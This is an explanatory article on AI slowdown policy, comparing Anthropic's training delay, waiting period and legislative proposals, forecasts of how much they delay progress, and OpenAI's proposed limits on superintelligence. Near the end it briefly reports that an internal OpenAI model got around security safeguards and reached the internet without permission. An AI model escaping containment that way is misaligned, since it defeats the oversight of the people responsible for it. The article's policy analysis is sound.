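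On recursive self-improvement, Amodei tried to solve a problem that Casar's narrower ban would also face, which is how to decide which uses of AI in AI research to prohibit. AI companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. In full recursive self-improvement, AI would improve itself with no human involved or able to understand the process. Amodei thought AI could not do this yet but might soon, and that no company should let it. Banning only full recursive self-improvement would barely affect companies today, while banning all use of AI in AI research would disrupt ordinary work at every leading laboratory.

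Amodei proposed a waiting period in which a significantly more capable model could not be used to work on future models' capabilities for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend that period substantially. No one would have to decide how much help from AI is too much, but lawmakers would still have to define "significantly more capable", and a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead of one large one.

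Amodei considered two ways to slow AI in general. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or forbid them to train or deploy models above certain levels of ability until their safeguards had improved enough. Johnson reported that Amodei was open to both but preferred the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Amodei suggested that Congress could give the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence the power to decide when a pause was necessary.

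He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, with the federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This aligned him with Public Citizen, a walkout partner that was fighting federal attempts to override state AI laws. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on this. He also agreed that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with every AI regulation.

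### How much a six-week delay slows AI

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explained in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the figure came from the group's model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The forecasters estimate when AI would reach a given level of ability with and without the delay, then compare the dates. Because they are unsure of many inputs, they get a wide range of results, and the median is the middle one.

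Anthropic's 42-day delay of one training run postpones the danger by only two or three days. The main reason is probably that its staff can continue their research with the models and chips they have, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

The group ran the same exercise for the waiting periods, looking at two milestones: the full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

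| Step | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, as Amodei proposed for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week wait has a larger effect than a single six-week delay because companies repeat it with each new model. If five new models in a row each had to wait 14 days, researchers would lose up to 70 days of help from the newest model, though they could still use older ones. The estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which would be difficult to enforce.

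One reason for caution about these numbers is that nobody has ever observed AI automating its own research, so the forecasters cannot check their model against a past case. Another is that they favor a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does, and a low estimate helps their argument. However, they thought the model slightly underestimated the effect of the training delay, and they praised the 14-day wait.

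The estimate also measures only one benefit, the postponement of powerful AI, which Amodei did not present as the main purpose of the six weeks. If Anthropic used the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as they would have without it.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ruled out a freeze about as firmly as Amodei had, writing that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they hoped AI laboratories would agree on these limits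 and require safeguards before each step up in capability.

Altman and Brockman argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

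The education writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little unfair, because a rule that made companies prove their safeguards before each step could stop them if an independent body judged the proof. But OpenAI proposed limits that can move, and Downes is close to right if the companies themselves decide when to move them.

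He also noted that OpenAI pointed to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The measure is precise and easy to calculate, but it is a poor basis for a limit "relative to people". *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were already worse at this task than fairly small models. A model can also become much better at hacking or research through reinforcement learning without predicting ordinary text any better.

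In September, before the walkouts, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and onto the internet without permission, Lotz reported. Anthropic's delay in November did not follow such an incident, so it is better evidence that a company will slow down before something goes wrong.

OpenAI's longer-term aims are harder to reconcile with the protesters'. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed "building an automated AI researcher" as part of the company's first main goal. OpenAI hoped to use this system to work on alignment and to find ways of keeping people involved as AI improves itself. According to Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman had said that month that pacing AI does not mean stopping innovation. A freeze on AI development would stop work on the automated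 researcher. Casar's narrower ban might not, if supervision by a few people counted as enough human direction.

### The companies' steps beside the freeze

Anthropic's steps affected training, releases and the use of AI in AI research, but only in part and only at one company.

| | What stops | What can continue | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | Research, post-training and sales of existing models | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, in January at the earliest |
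| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Training and internal use | Its misuse classifiers improve |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | The same research with older models | 14 days pass |
| OpenAI's proposal | Nothing until companies agree on limits | Building smarter AI within the limits | Limits loosen as safeguards improve |
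| October 20 freeze | "AI development" | Probably the use of existing models | A plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits |

The marchers who feared extinction got a little of what they wanted. The waiting period and the outside evaluators both address the danger of AI that improves itself faster than people can check it. But Anthropic can end any of its steps at any time, as it showed in February when it dropped its earlier promise to pause. Amodei asked for a law, which could keep the company from doing so.

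The students who feared for their jobs got almost nothing. The models already on sale could do the same work in December as in October. Amodei's five principles for legislation do not include sharing AI's profits, and the limits OpenAI proposed would apply to systems far more capable than those that can replace a junior programmer. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI offered the public a direct vote or veto. Under Amodei's plan, people would influence AI through Congress and a federal agency, while OpenAI hoped the laboratories would agree on limits among themselves.

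The protesters could use the estimate of two to three days to argue for a broad freeze. If stopping one pretraining run while research continues gains so little time, a freeze would also have to cover research to cause a substantial delay, but it would then be far harder to enforce.

The AI Futures Project came closer to the protesters' position than either company did. Lifland and his colleagues doubted that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI, and thought it would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, they concluded that the United States would probably need an international agreement. They recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined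 to race anyway, they said, American companies should resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.
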